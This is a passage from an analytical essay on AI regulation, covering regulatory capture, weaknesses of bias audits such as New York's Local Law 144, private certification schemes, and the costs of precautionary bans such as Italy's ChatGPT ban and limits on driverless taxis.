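The best-measured precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which took effect on 25 May 2018. It covers almost every organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU and gives small ones few exemptions.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected web technology vendors, the outside companies that provide websites with services such as advertising and audience measurement. They tracked the vendors on more than 27,000 leading websites. One week after the law took effect, sites used 15% fewer vendors for EU users. Sites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. The researchers measured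 concentration with an index that sums the squares of the vendors' market shares, so it rises when large vendors gain at the expense of small ones. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase.

By the end of 2018, the overall changes in vendor use and concentration had disappeared, but they persisted among advertising vendors, the category that regulators watched most closely. This is consistent with strict enforcement favouring large suppliers, though a single category is thin evidence.

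Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. In their model of the market, the GDPR reduced long-run app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third. The loss is this large because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so halving the number of new apps also removes many that would have been successful. The estimate leaves out any gains in privacy. Google also tightened its own store rules in these years, so the law may not explain the whole decline.

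The large technology companies lobbied to weaken the GDPR while the EU was drafting it, but the law still increased their market share, at least for a while. A strict law can therefore protect the leading companies even if they did nothing to bring it about.

These findings apply best to companies that build AI into products such as hiring software or medical tools. Many of them are small, and their customers may worry about legal risk. A hospital that could be liable for a supplier's mistakes has a reason to choose a well-known supplier, much as websites kept Google and dropped lesser-known vendors. The findings apply less well to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A company that can spend $1 billion on training a model will not abandon it over a $2 million compliance bill, which is 0.2% of the training cost.

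### Exemptions for small developers

Legislators can also exempt small companies, and several have. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act caps each fine at a fixed sum or a share of turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones.

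In the invented example, an exemption for companies with fewer than 200,000 subscriptions would save all 20 small companies. The large company would pay $2 million and gain no customers. The best reply to the claim that AI safety laws are designed to drive out start-ups is that a law that applies only to the largest companies does little to harm small ones.

But an exemption can discourage growth. A company with just under 200,000 subscriptions earns almost $4 million. Once it reaches 200,000, it owes the full $2 million, and it needs 300,000 subscriptions to earn $4 million again. It might stay small or sell itself to the market leader. Legislators can reduce this effect by phasing duties in as a company grows.

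Exemptions can also shrink over time. Ball warns that a threshold based on the characteristics of today's best models will cover many more models as the technology advances, including those of companies that may be unable to comply. He would rather regulate the leading companies themselves, including their internal processes and every model they build. A revenue threshold is less prone to this problem, but it does not cover a small company with a dangerous model.

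### What AI companies ask for

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with policy experts about how industry influences AI policy, held in January and February 2024. Most of the experts worked in the United States, at universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and two were current or former congressional staffers. The team did not approach anyone then employed by a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and the experts spoke anonymously.

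Wei and colleagues count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence helped bring it about. The GDPR's effect on competition would fail the industry influence condition. The public interest condition is hard to apply to AI, because the experts named 14 different goals that regulation should serve.

The team sorted possible outcomes of capture into three groups. The first is flawed policy content, such as rules that are too weak, high barriers to entry, product standards that suit particular companies, or a poor trade-off between goals such as safety and justice. The second is uneven enforcement. The third is poor institutional design, such as an agency without funds or a weak federal law that overrides stronger state laws.

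Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted it. One said that AI developers were not trying to build barriers through regulation because they had not yet commercialised their products, a reason that no longer holds. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run cost a billion dollars. At the time, most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured.

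They also said which channels of influence mattered most. These were the most common answers.

| Channel | How it works | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer debate towards some problems and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies and trade associations lobby officials directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund or promote research that officials then rely on | 10 |
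| Information management | Companies decide what officials learn about their products | 9 |

The published abstract of *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* adds media capture and officials' deference to high-status people, each cited in seven interviews. These figures count the experts who considered a channel important and do not measure how much it changed policy.

Lobbying records show that industry lobbies on AI far more than its critics do. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry organisations had hired 85% of them. One expert told the team that 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in 2025 that 55% of the 143 members it counted on the committee drafting technical standards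 for the AI Act came from companies or consultancies. The committee has real power because a company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law. Officials also need the companies' expertise, and a seat count does not show whether members wrote demanding standards, lax ones or none. One of Wei's experts suspected some companies of deliberately slowing the work down.

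The evidence from public comments to regulators is different. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests whether companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence, as the theory of information capture predicts. It uses 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten US federal agencies. The researchers used a language model to extract each citation and checked the model's accuracy on a sample they had labelled by hand.

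Businesses cited less evidence than most other groups. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which may mean that companies leave legal arguments to their associations.

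Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture, but they did not test whether comments changed any rule. They also note that industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. A company with good access to officials may have little need to submit heavily footnoted comments.

### Capture towards strong rules and towards weak ones

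In debates about AI, "regulatory capture" usually means Stigler's version, in which established companies support strict rules that keep others out. Scholars of regulation also use the term for companies that get rules weakened. Stigler's version is a case of strong but misdirected governance, because the government has high capacity and uses it against the leading companies' competitors. If industry persuades a government not to regulate, the result is weak governance.

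Much of the evidence from AI concerns the weakening of rules. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how companies can use safety and privacy techniques to escape regulation. Some techniques help companies avoid existing law. In 2021, Google told the EU that privacy-enhancing methods would make it difficult to give officials the direct access to datasets that the draft AI Act required. Other techniques influence future law. Companies present tests of dangerous capabilities as a rigorous but young science, commit to safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability, and urge governments not to legislate too early. Yew and Judge worry that officials who judge a technique only by its advertised purpose will overlook its effect on regulation, though they do not claim that the techniques protect no one.

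AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* identifies 27 patterns of corporate capture and reports a larger count, with 249 cases in 100 articles about the final negotiations on the AI Act and three global AI summits. The total covers any process that makes public bodies serve corporations, so it is not a count of strict rules that shut out competitors.

The two kinds of capture can occur in the same law. Some of Wei's experts feared that industry would get duties shifted from the developers of general-purpose models to the companies that deploy them, leaving developers with weak rules and their customers with strict ones. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, this can make the finished product less safe even if every company obeys the rules. This arrangement counts as strong but misdirected governance if the state seriously enforces the customers' duties.

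A voluntary standard can also later become a strict rule. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. If a legislature wrote the leaders' testing framework into law, the leaders would comply at little cost, and the law would reflect their view of which dangers matter.

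A company's support for a law is not evidence that the law is bad. AI companies backed some of the state audit laws of 2026, and a company that already pays for careful testing has an honest reason to want its competitors to pay too. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that favour regulation in public are much less supportive in private, so public support is also an unreliable guide to what a company wants. It is more useful to work out who would bear the cost of a particular clause and whether a smaller competitor could afford it.

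### Private regulators as a remedy

To avoid giving one agency all the power, Ball proposes that the government authorise and oversee several private bodies, each with its own standards and methods. A frontier developer could choose to join one, and that body would certify that the developer took more care than the law ordinarily requires. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Developers that did not join would remain under existing law. Because the private bodies would compete, no single set of rules would bind the whole industry.

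One objection is that a developer may choose the most lenient certifying body. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Wei and colleagues list private regulators among the possible targets of capture, citing the example of an auditor who grows too close to a client. Ball's scheme includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. It could also favour the leaders if certification were expensive, because smaller developers who could not afford it would remain exposed to lawsuits from which the leaders were protected.

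Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed a compulsory version, in which governments set targets and AI companies must hire a licensed private regulator to show that they meet those targets. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, modelled how governments should pay such regulators. In the model, a regulator can spend money on detecting unsafe work, or save it and detect nothing. AI companies see the regulator's choice and then decide how careful to be.

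If a regulator earns a bounty for each unsafe company it catches, and companies behave safely whenever they face a good regulator, the good regulator catches nobody and loses the money it spent on quality. Bova and colleagues instead recommend paying every regulator unless the government finds that it missed unsafe work it should have caught. If the payment is g for each company regulated and quality costs 1, a good regulator whose companies all behave safely earns g − 1. A poor regulator whose companies cut corners earns nothing if the government always finds out, so quality is more profitable whenever g is greater than 1.

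If the government detects a failure only with probability q, the poor regulator earns (1 − q)g on average, and quality is more profitable only if qg is greater than 1. A government that detects half of the failures must therefore pay more than twice the cost of quality, and one that detects a tenth must pay more than ten times the cost. Bova and colleagues think capture is less likely with many regulators than with one, but they do not claim to have solved it. The government still needs enough expertise of its own to notice what the private regulators miss, and enough independence from the industry to stop paying them when it notices a failure.

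## The view that audits and documentation produce paperwork instead of safety

Governments that regulate AI usually require companies to hire auditors, assess their own products or keep records. They then rely on the resulting documents and seldom test the AI systems themselves. Critics call much of this compliance theatre, meaning that it satisfies a rule's formal demands without reducing the harm the rule addresses. A regulator can fully enforce such a rule and still leave the systems as biased or dangerous as before.

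### How an audit should work

An auditor compares an AI system with a fixed set of requirements and reports whether it meets them. A complete audit has five steps.

1. Lawmakers or a standards body turn a goal, such as fair hiring, into criteria that an outsider can check.
2. The auditor learns what the system does and how the company uses it.
3. The auditor tests the system, or examines tests that the company has run.
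4. The auditor decides whether the system meets each criterion and publishes at least part of the result.
5. The company corrects any failure, or a regulator, a court or its customers penalise it.

In a conformity assessment, the manufacturer or a licensed body it hires checks a product against the law's requirements before it goes on sale, and the manufacturer signs a declaration that the product complies. A documentation duty only requires the company to record how it built and tested a system, so that officials can check its claims or investigate an accident later.

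All of these can produce paperwork without improving safety, and for similar reasons. The criteria may measure something other than the harm. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one who reports bad news. Officials may file a bad result and do nothing about it.

The auditor's access to the system also matters. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should at least be able to send a system their own queries and see its answers. Otherwise they depend on what the company shows them. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, would let the company do the testing and have the auditor judge the quality of its evidence. They work at or with BABL AI, a firm that sells such audits. They argue that having the company do the testing costs less and keeps the tester separate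 from the judge, but concede that direct testing by the auditor may protect better against rubber-stamping.

### Power's argument

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made the original case against audits of this kind in *The Audit Society* (1997). He wrote about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. Auditors cannot inspect everything a large organisation does, so they inspect its internal controls. A hospital's auditors might confirm that it has a procedure for reviewing treatments but learn little about whether patients recover.

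Power thought auditing could go wrong in two ways. In "decoupling", a compliance office produces the evidence auditors want while everyone else works as before. In "colonisation", staff reorganise their real work around what auditors can check, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts. Both waste money, but colonisation can also make a company less safe.

He also observed that a failed audit tends to bring demands for more auditing. Lam and colleagues use his phrase "regress of mistrust" for the result. The public has to trust the auditor instead of the company, and the auditor then needs to be audited too.

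Power's book interprets British institutions and does not measure how often audits fail. Failure is hard to measure because nobody can see what an audited organisation would have done without the audit. A hiring law in New York and an experiment in India provide some of the missing evidence.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the company, but the employer chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

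The main number in each audit is the impact ratio. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is

0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software.

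*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked how many employers had posted the audit reports and notices to applicants. In late 2023, 155 students acting as job seekers spent up to 30 minutes looking for these documents from each of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used hiring software at all. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. Two employers can use identical software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether it is covered. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer was required to have one, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".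 Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

Audit firms told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and kept it private, even though the law covered their software. Publishing a poor ratio could help a rejected applicant sue under other discrimination laws, while the city's fine for not posting is at most $547,500 a year and the city was not looking for offenders.

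The New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

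The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which Timko and Schmidt wrote for DCI Consulting, a firm that conducts many of the bias audits the law requires. But the city declined to look for violations that no one had complained about. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave it no power to do so, but the comptroller concluded that it did.

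### What the published audits measured

The employers that did comply show what the law would produce if everyone obeyed it. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits, published in 44 reports up to November 2024. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of these audits. Wright and colleagues had earlier found only nine ratios that low among 386. The findings differ because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, so a few low ones can affect many audits, and because Gerchick's sample was much larger.

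Many of the ratios are weak evidence of how the software treats applicants. The rules allow auditors to use "test data" when there are too few records of real applicants, and about 16% of the reports used it. At least one auditor made up the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the ratios calculated from them did not depend on the software.

Missing information was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. Suppose another 50 applicants in the example above had not stated their sex. If all were women the software rejected, the selection rate for women would be 40 ÷ 150, or 0.27, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.53. If all were women it advanced, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below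 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share was 28%.

When software scores applicants, the auditor reports how often each group scores above the median, although employers may interview only the highest scorers. For example, if 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the ten highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those ten, no woman gets an interview.

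In real data, an audit's result can depend heavily on the cut-off, the lowest score that counts as success. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, had a language model rate 801 applicants for teaching jobs in Texas from 1 to 5. When only a 5 counted as success, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White ones. When a 4 was enough, White applicants did better, and when a 3 was enough, the groups were nearly equal. The estimated differences at the two higher cut-offs were imprecise, but an auditor who reported only one cut-off would have missed that the result changed with it.

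An impact ratio also cannot separate bias in the software from differences among the applicants. To separate the two, Gaebler and colleagues made eight copies of each application, changing only the name, pronouns and other signs of race and sex. Across eight language models, the copies with female names scored moderately higher than those with male names, and copies with Black, Hispanic or Asian names generally scored higher than those with White names. However, software that ignores names would pass this test even if it penalised something closely linked to race.

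Eticas, a firm that sells software for Local Law 144 audits, has itself criticized the law. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) objects that an employer may use data from any period and any place. The law also lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which in New York often means Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. This exemption avoids unreliable ratios for very small groups, but it also leaves out some of the people the law is meant to protect. Because the hiring software is only one stage of the process, an audit of its rankings does not show who got the job.

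"Measuring the wrong things helps no one," they write, because companies then spend money on compliance that does not improve their systems. Eticas sells a more thorough audit, so it would gain from a broader law, but most of its criticisms match the independent researchers' findings.

### What stricter enforcement would change

Local Law 144 has so far been a poor example of strong but misdirected governance, because the city barely enforced it. Whether the law is misdirected depends on which of its faults would remain if the city enforced it fully.

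| Fault | Would full enforcement fix it? |
|---|---|
| Employers that owe an audit do not post one | Yes |
| Complaints do not reach the department | Yes |
| City reviewers overlook errors in audits | Yes |
| Employers give software slightly less weight, so that the law does not cover it | No |
| Auditors do not know many applicants' race or sex | No |
| The median score hides how the employer really selects people | No |
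| An audit finds a large disparity and the employer changes nothing | No |

According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), the mayor has expanded the department's budget, staff and technical capacity, and its new commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early focus. We may soon see how much the remaining faults matter. If the audits stay the same, the additional inspectors will mostly obtain more impact ratios.

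Other laws can give those ratios legal consequences. In December 2025, New York State wrote into its human rights law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, whatever the employer intended. State courts already largely accepted such claims. The National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out that the change makes it riskier to keep using software after an audit has revealed a disparity. An employer might fix the software, but it might also hide the audit or restrict the software's role so that an audit is no longer required.

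Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers stopped using hiring software altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because the law does not require an audit of the human recruiters who replace the software.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to commission a yearly pollution audit from an outside firm and send it to the regulator. Factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a different arrangement would make the audits more honest.

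The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories over two years. About half of the factories, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made several changes at once.

- They assigned the auditor at random, so the factory had no say.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat some of the auditor's measurements.
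- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied.

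The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The reduction came mostly from the worst polluters. Truthful reports evidently made owners expect trouble from a regulator that could close their factories.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. It does show that changing how auditors are paid can make an ineffective rule effective. A second experiment in Gujarat, which Duflo and colleagues published in 2018, found that extra inspections helped less than honest measurement had. The regulator doubled its inspections of some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The researchers suspected poor targeting, because inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on the random visits than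 on the visits officials chose.

Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund has limits as a repair for AI audits. Gujarat's auditors lied about a quantity that everyone agreed was harmful and that engineers could remeasure. In New York, the same changes might lead fewer auditors to use random scores, but an honest auditor would still calculate the ratio that the law prescribes, and the employer could still ignore it.

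### Self-assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, mark exams or assess creditworthiness. Their developers must manage risks, check the quality of the data, allow for human oversight, and test the systems' accuracy and security. They must also write technical documentation and keep it for ten years.

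For most of these systems, the company carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks its quality controls and documentation against the law, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark that European products carry, and registers the system in an EU database. The EU doesn't require an outside auditor for hiring software that would need one in New York, though the European assessment covers far more than New York's one ratio. The Act requires an outside assessor mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need one, such as many medical devices.

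The company usually assesses its own system, so it bears the cost and has complete access. It must correct any fault it finds before selling the system, but it also decides whether there is one. The external check comes from national authorities, which can demand the documentation and data, order the company to withdraw a system, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The value of the self-assessment therefore depends on how often these authorities check whether the documentation is accurate.

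European product law has long let makers of toys and many machines certify their own goods. Outside assessment doesn't guarantee safety either. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, the German body that PIP paid to assess its quality system, always announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the silicone. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that such bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, unless they had evidence that something was wrong. The EU has since required surprise audits of companies that make riskier medical devices.

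Nobody has yet seen how well the AI Act's assessments work. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but that summer the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did so partly because the technical standards were late. The committee that writes those standards, where industry has many seats, will largely decide what the assessments measure. The delay is a case of weak governance, and it neither supports nor refutes the charge that the assessments will be empty.

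### State audit laws in America

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of AI developers from 2028. Clients can still choose and pay an independent auditor, as they do in New York. What the auditors examine will matter as much as their independence. It is fairly easy to check whether a developer kept the promises in its own safety plan, but a developer can pass by promising little. Judging whether a frontier model is safe is much harder, because no measure of catastrophic risk is as widely accepted as Gujarat's pollution limits. To judge that, an auditor would need to query the model and probably also see internal versions that the public cannot use.

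California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, resembles Ball's voluntary scheme of private regulators. The state's attorney general would approve the private bodies, and each would set out how it planned to test and monitor models. If a body withdrew a developer's certificate, the developer would lose its defence against some lawsuits, so a bad finding would have real consequences. But bodies that relied on developers' fees would be tempted to be lenient, as the rating agencies were.

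AB 1405, also from California, provides for a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would make it harder for a discredited auditor to keep working unnoticed, but companies could still choose the most lenient auditor on the list.

States can also regulate results directly. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). An employer cannot satisfy that rule with a report alone. Colorado passed a law requiring risk assessments of AI used in important decisions such as hiring, but in May 2026 repealed it and imposed more limited duties. The state never enforced the original law, according to the National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

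### The case for imperfect audits

Defenders of early audit laws argue that a new profession needs time to improve. Financial auditing had existed for well over a century when Enron, an American energy company with a leading auditor, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Congress then created a public body to inspect auditors. AI auditing still has few agreed methods or qualifications, and Lam and colleagues argue that it needs public criteria, trained and accredited auditors, and published results. A legal requirement gives auditing firms paying customers while they develop these. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino welcome Local Law 144 for this reason, despite their criticisms.

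Many of the people who make this argument earn their living from audits. Firms that have built their business on a particular test may also resist replacing it with a better one.

The argument that audits build a public record is stronger. Researchers could expose the faults in New York's audits only because the law required employers to publish them. If companies could have kept their audits confidential, the random scores might never have been discovered. Gerchick and colleagues turned the audits into an open dataset and proposed ten improvements for future laws. These include a central archive, a standard format and a ban on overwriting old reports, all of which would cost little.

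A record of this kind improves safety only if legislators use it to revise the test. The comptroller's recommendations that New York City accepted mostly concern complaints, training and reviews, and would not change the impact ratio. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators also pick a small share of audited systems at random and run them with the developers and auditors, to verify the data and look for bias that the ratio misses. Gujarat's engineers did something similar when they repeated the auditors' measurements.

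## The view that precaution blocks beneficial uses of AI

A precautionary freeze is a government ban, moratorium or approval delay that keeps a product off the market until someone shows that it is safe. An audit rule, by contrast, usually lets a company keep selling its product during the audit. Critics of precautionary freezes accept that some AI products are dangerous, but they think officials demand too much proof because the people a delay harms seldom find out. If they are right, better enforcement increases the harm, since fewer people can get a useful product despite the ban.

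### Why the cost of delay is hard to see

If a regulator approves a medical device that kills patients, journalists can find the victims and their families can sue. If it blocks a device that would have saved patients, those patients die of their illness, and even their doctors can't tell which of them the device would have saved. An official may therefore lose her job for approving a dangerous device, but rarely for blocking a useful one.

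One way to compare the two errors is by expected loss, the size of each loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose a company wants to sell hospitals an AI tool that gives early warning of infections. All the numbers here are invented. The tool has a 10% chance of being faulty, in which case it will kill 600 people before anyone notices. If it is sound, it will save 200 lives in its first year.

| Decision | Deaths if the tool is sound (90%) | Deaths if it is faulty (10%) | Expected deaths |
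|---|---|---|---|
| Approve now | 0 | 600 | 60 |
| Block for a year | 200 | 0 | 180 |

The regulator should approve the tool. Blocking it would be better only if the chance of a fault were above 25%, the point at which either decision would lead to 150 deaths on average.

But suppose the officials give a death that nobody will blame on them a tenth of the weight of one that makes the news. They then count the 180 deaths from blocking the tool as 18, which is fewer than the 60 from allowing it, so they block it. Even if they are honest and well staffed and every hospital obeys them, their decision leads to 120 more deaths on average than allowing the tool would.

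The same arithmetic can favour caution if the possible harm is large enough. A six-month trial that was certain to find any fault would save 60 lives on average, but the delay would lead to 90 deaths, so the trial would not be worthwhile. If a faulty tool would kill 6,000 people instead of 600, the trial would save 600 lives on average, and the delay would still lead to 90 deaths. Delay makes most sense when the possible harm is very large or when officials could not stop it once it had begun.

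### What precaution cost in energy and medicine

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Japan shut down its reactors and burned more fossil fuel. Electricity prices rose, by as much as 38% in some regions. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied the effect on deaths in a 2019 working paper. The economists could compare regions because prices had risen most where utilities had relied most on nuclear power. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity, and more people died in very cold weather.

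They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which hold 28% of the population. For comparison, they cited about 1,230 deaths from the evacuation around the plant and a projection of 130 from radiation. Their figure does not subtract any benefit from a lower risk of another accident. It also depends on how the government handled the shutdown, because subsidised heating might have prevented many of the deaths.

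Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity in 2011. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, estimated the effects by training a machine learning model on power plant data from 2010 to 2019 and using it to predict each plant's hourly output with and without the closures. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables. The closures cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution raised the risk of death.

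A widely quoted figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year comes from an earlier working paper. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reported the paper's estimate of the total cost as $12.2 billion a year, including $8.7 billion from pollution. The pollution cost comes to almost $8 million per death, so the total depends heavily on the dollar value the economists assigned to a life. The published range is lower, but Jarvis and colleagues still concluded that only someone who greatly overestimated the risk or cost of a nuclear accident could think the phaseout's benefits exceeded its costs.

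The policy still remained popular. In *Out of phase*, Deschenes (2022) cites a 2015 survey in which 81% of Germans supported it. He suggests that many of them remembered the fear after Chernobyl, while deaths from lung disease are hard to trace to a particular coal plant.

Drug regulation provides evidence about what happens when a regulator speeds up. In 1992, Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines for approving medicines. Tomas Philipson, a former senior economic adviser at the FDA, and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn as unsafe led to the loss of at most 56,000 years of life.

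The comparison is less direct than it looks because Philipson and colleagues estimated the economic value of earlier sales and converted it into years of life, rather than counting patients whom the new drugs saved. In the same year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although the FDA disputed their analysis. Still, much of the gain in speed came from hiring reviewers, which suggests that a regulator with more capacity can sometimes be careful with less delay.

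### Freezes on particular uses of AI

In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, citing privacy. TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban* dates the ban to 1 April. OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored the service about four weeks later, after changing its privacy notices and adding an age check.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to study how much programmers gained from it. They measured the code that people posted on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing software, and compared the change in Italy with the change in other European countries over the same days. In the first version of their paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Search and network data showed that many Italians had found ways around the block.

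The later version, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), supersedes the earlier estimate of a 50% fall and is less favourable to critics of the ban. It used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users. Under the ban, experienced programmers in Italy became less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. Perhaps the novices had been losing time on AI suggestions they could not judge.

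Neither version measures the ban's effect on privacy, which it was meant to protect. The ban was also partly a case of weak governance, since OpenAI obeyed it but many users got around it. TechRadar reported a 400% rise in traffic from Italy through VPNs, which can hide a user's location, but that figure came from AtlasVPN, a company that sold a VPN service. A ban that people could not evade would probably have hurt programmers more.

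Driverless taxis give critics a better case, because their benefit is fewer injuries. In 2025, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, published a study of 56.7 million miles its cars had driven without a human at the wheel. It compared them with an estimate for human drivers on similar roads. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. Waymo employees did the analysis, but American law requires the company to report its crashes to a federal regulator, so outsiders can check part of the data. The 85% figure is imprecise because serious crashes are rare, and human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported.

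New York State has long required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel. In February 2026 its governor withdrew a proposal to allow limited driverless taxi services outside New York City. The safety benefit lost through this caution depends on how much driving the taxis would have taken over. If they took over 2% of the state's driving and cut serious crashes on those miles by 85%, Waymo's figure, the state's total would fall by 1.7%. The benefit would be smaller if many passengers would otherwise have taken the subway, which is much safer than a car. A year's delay therefore does little harm at first, but more as companies become able to run larger fleets.

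The evidence of benefit is weaker for AI therapy, which Illinois restricted in August 2025. The law bars companies from offering therapy by AI and therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for tasks such as keeping records.

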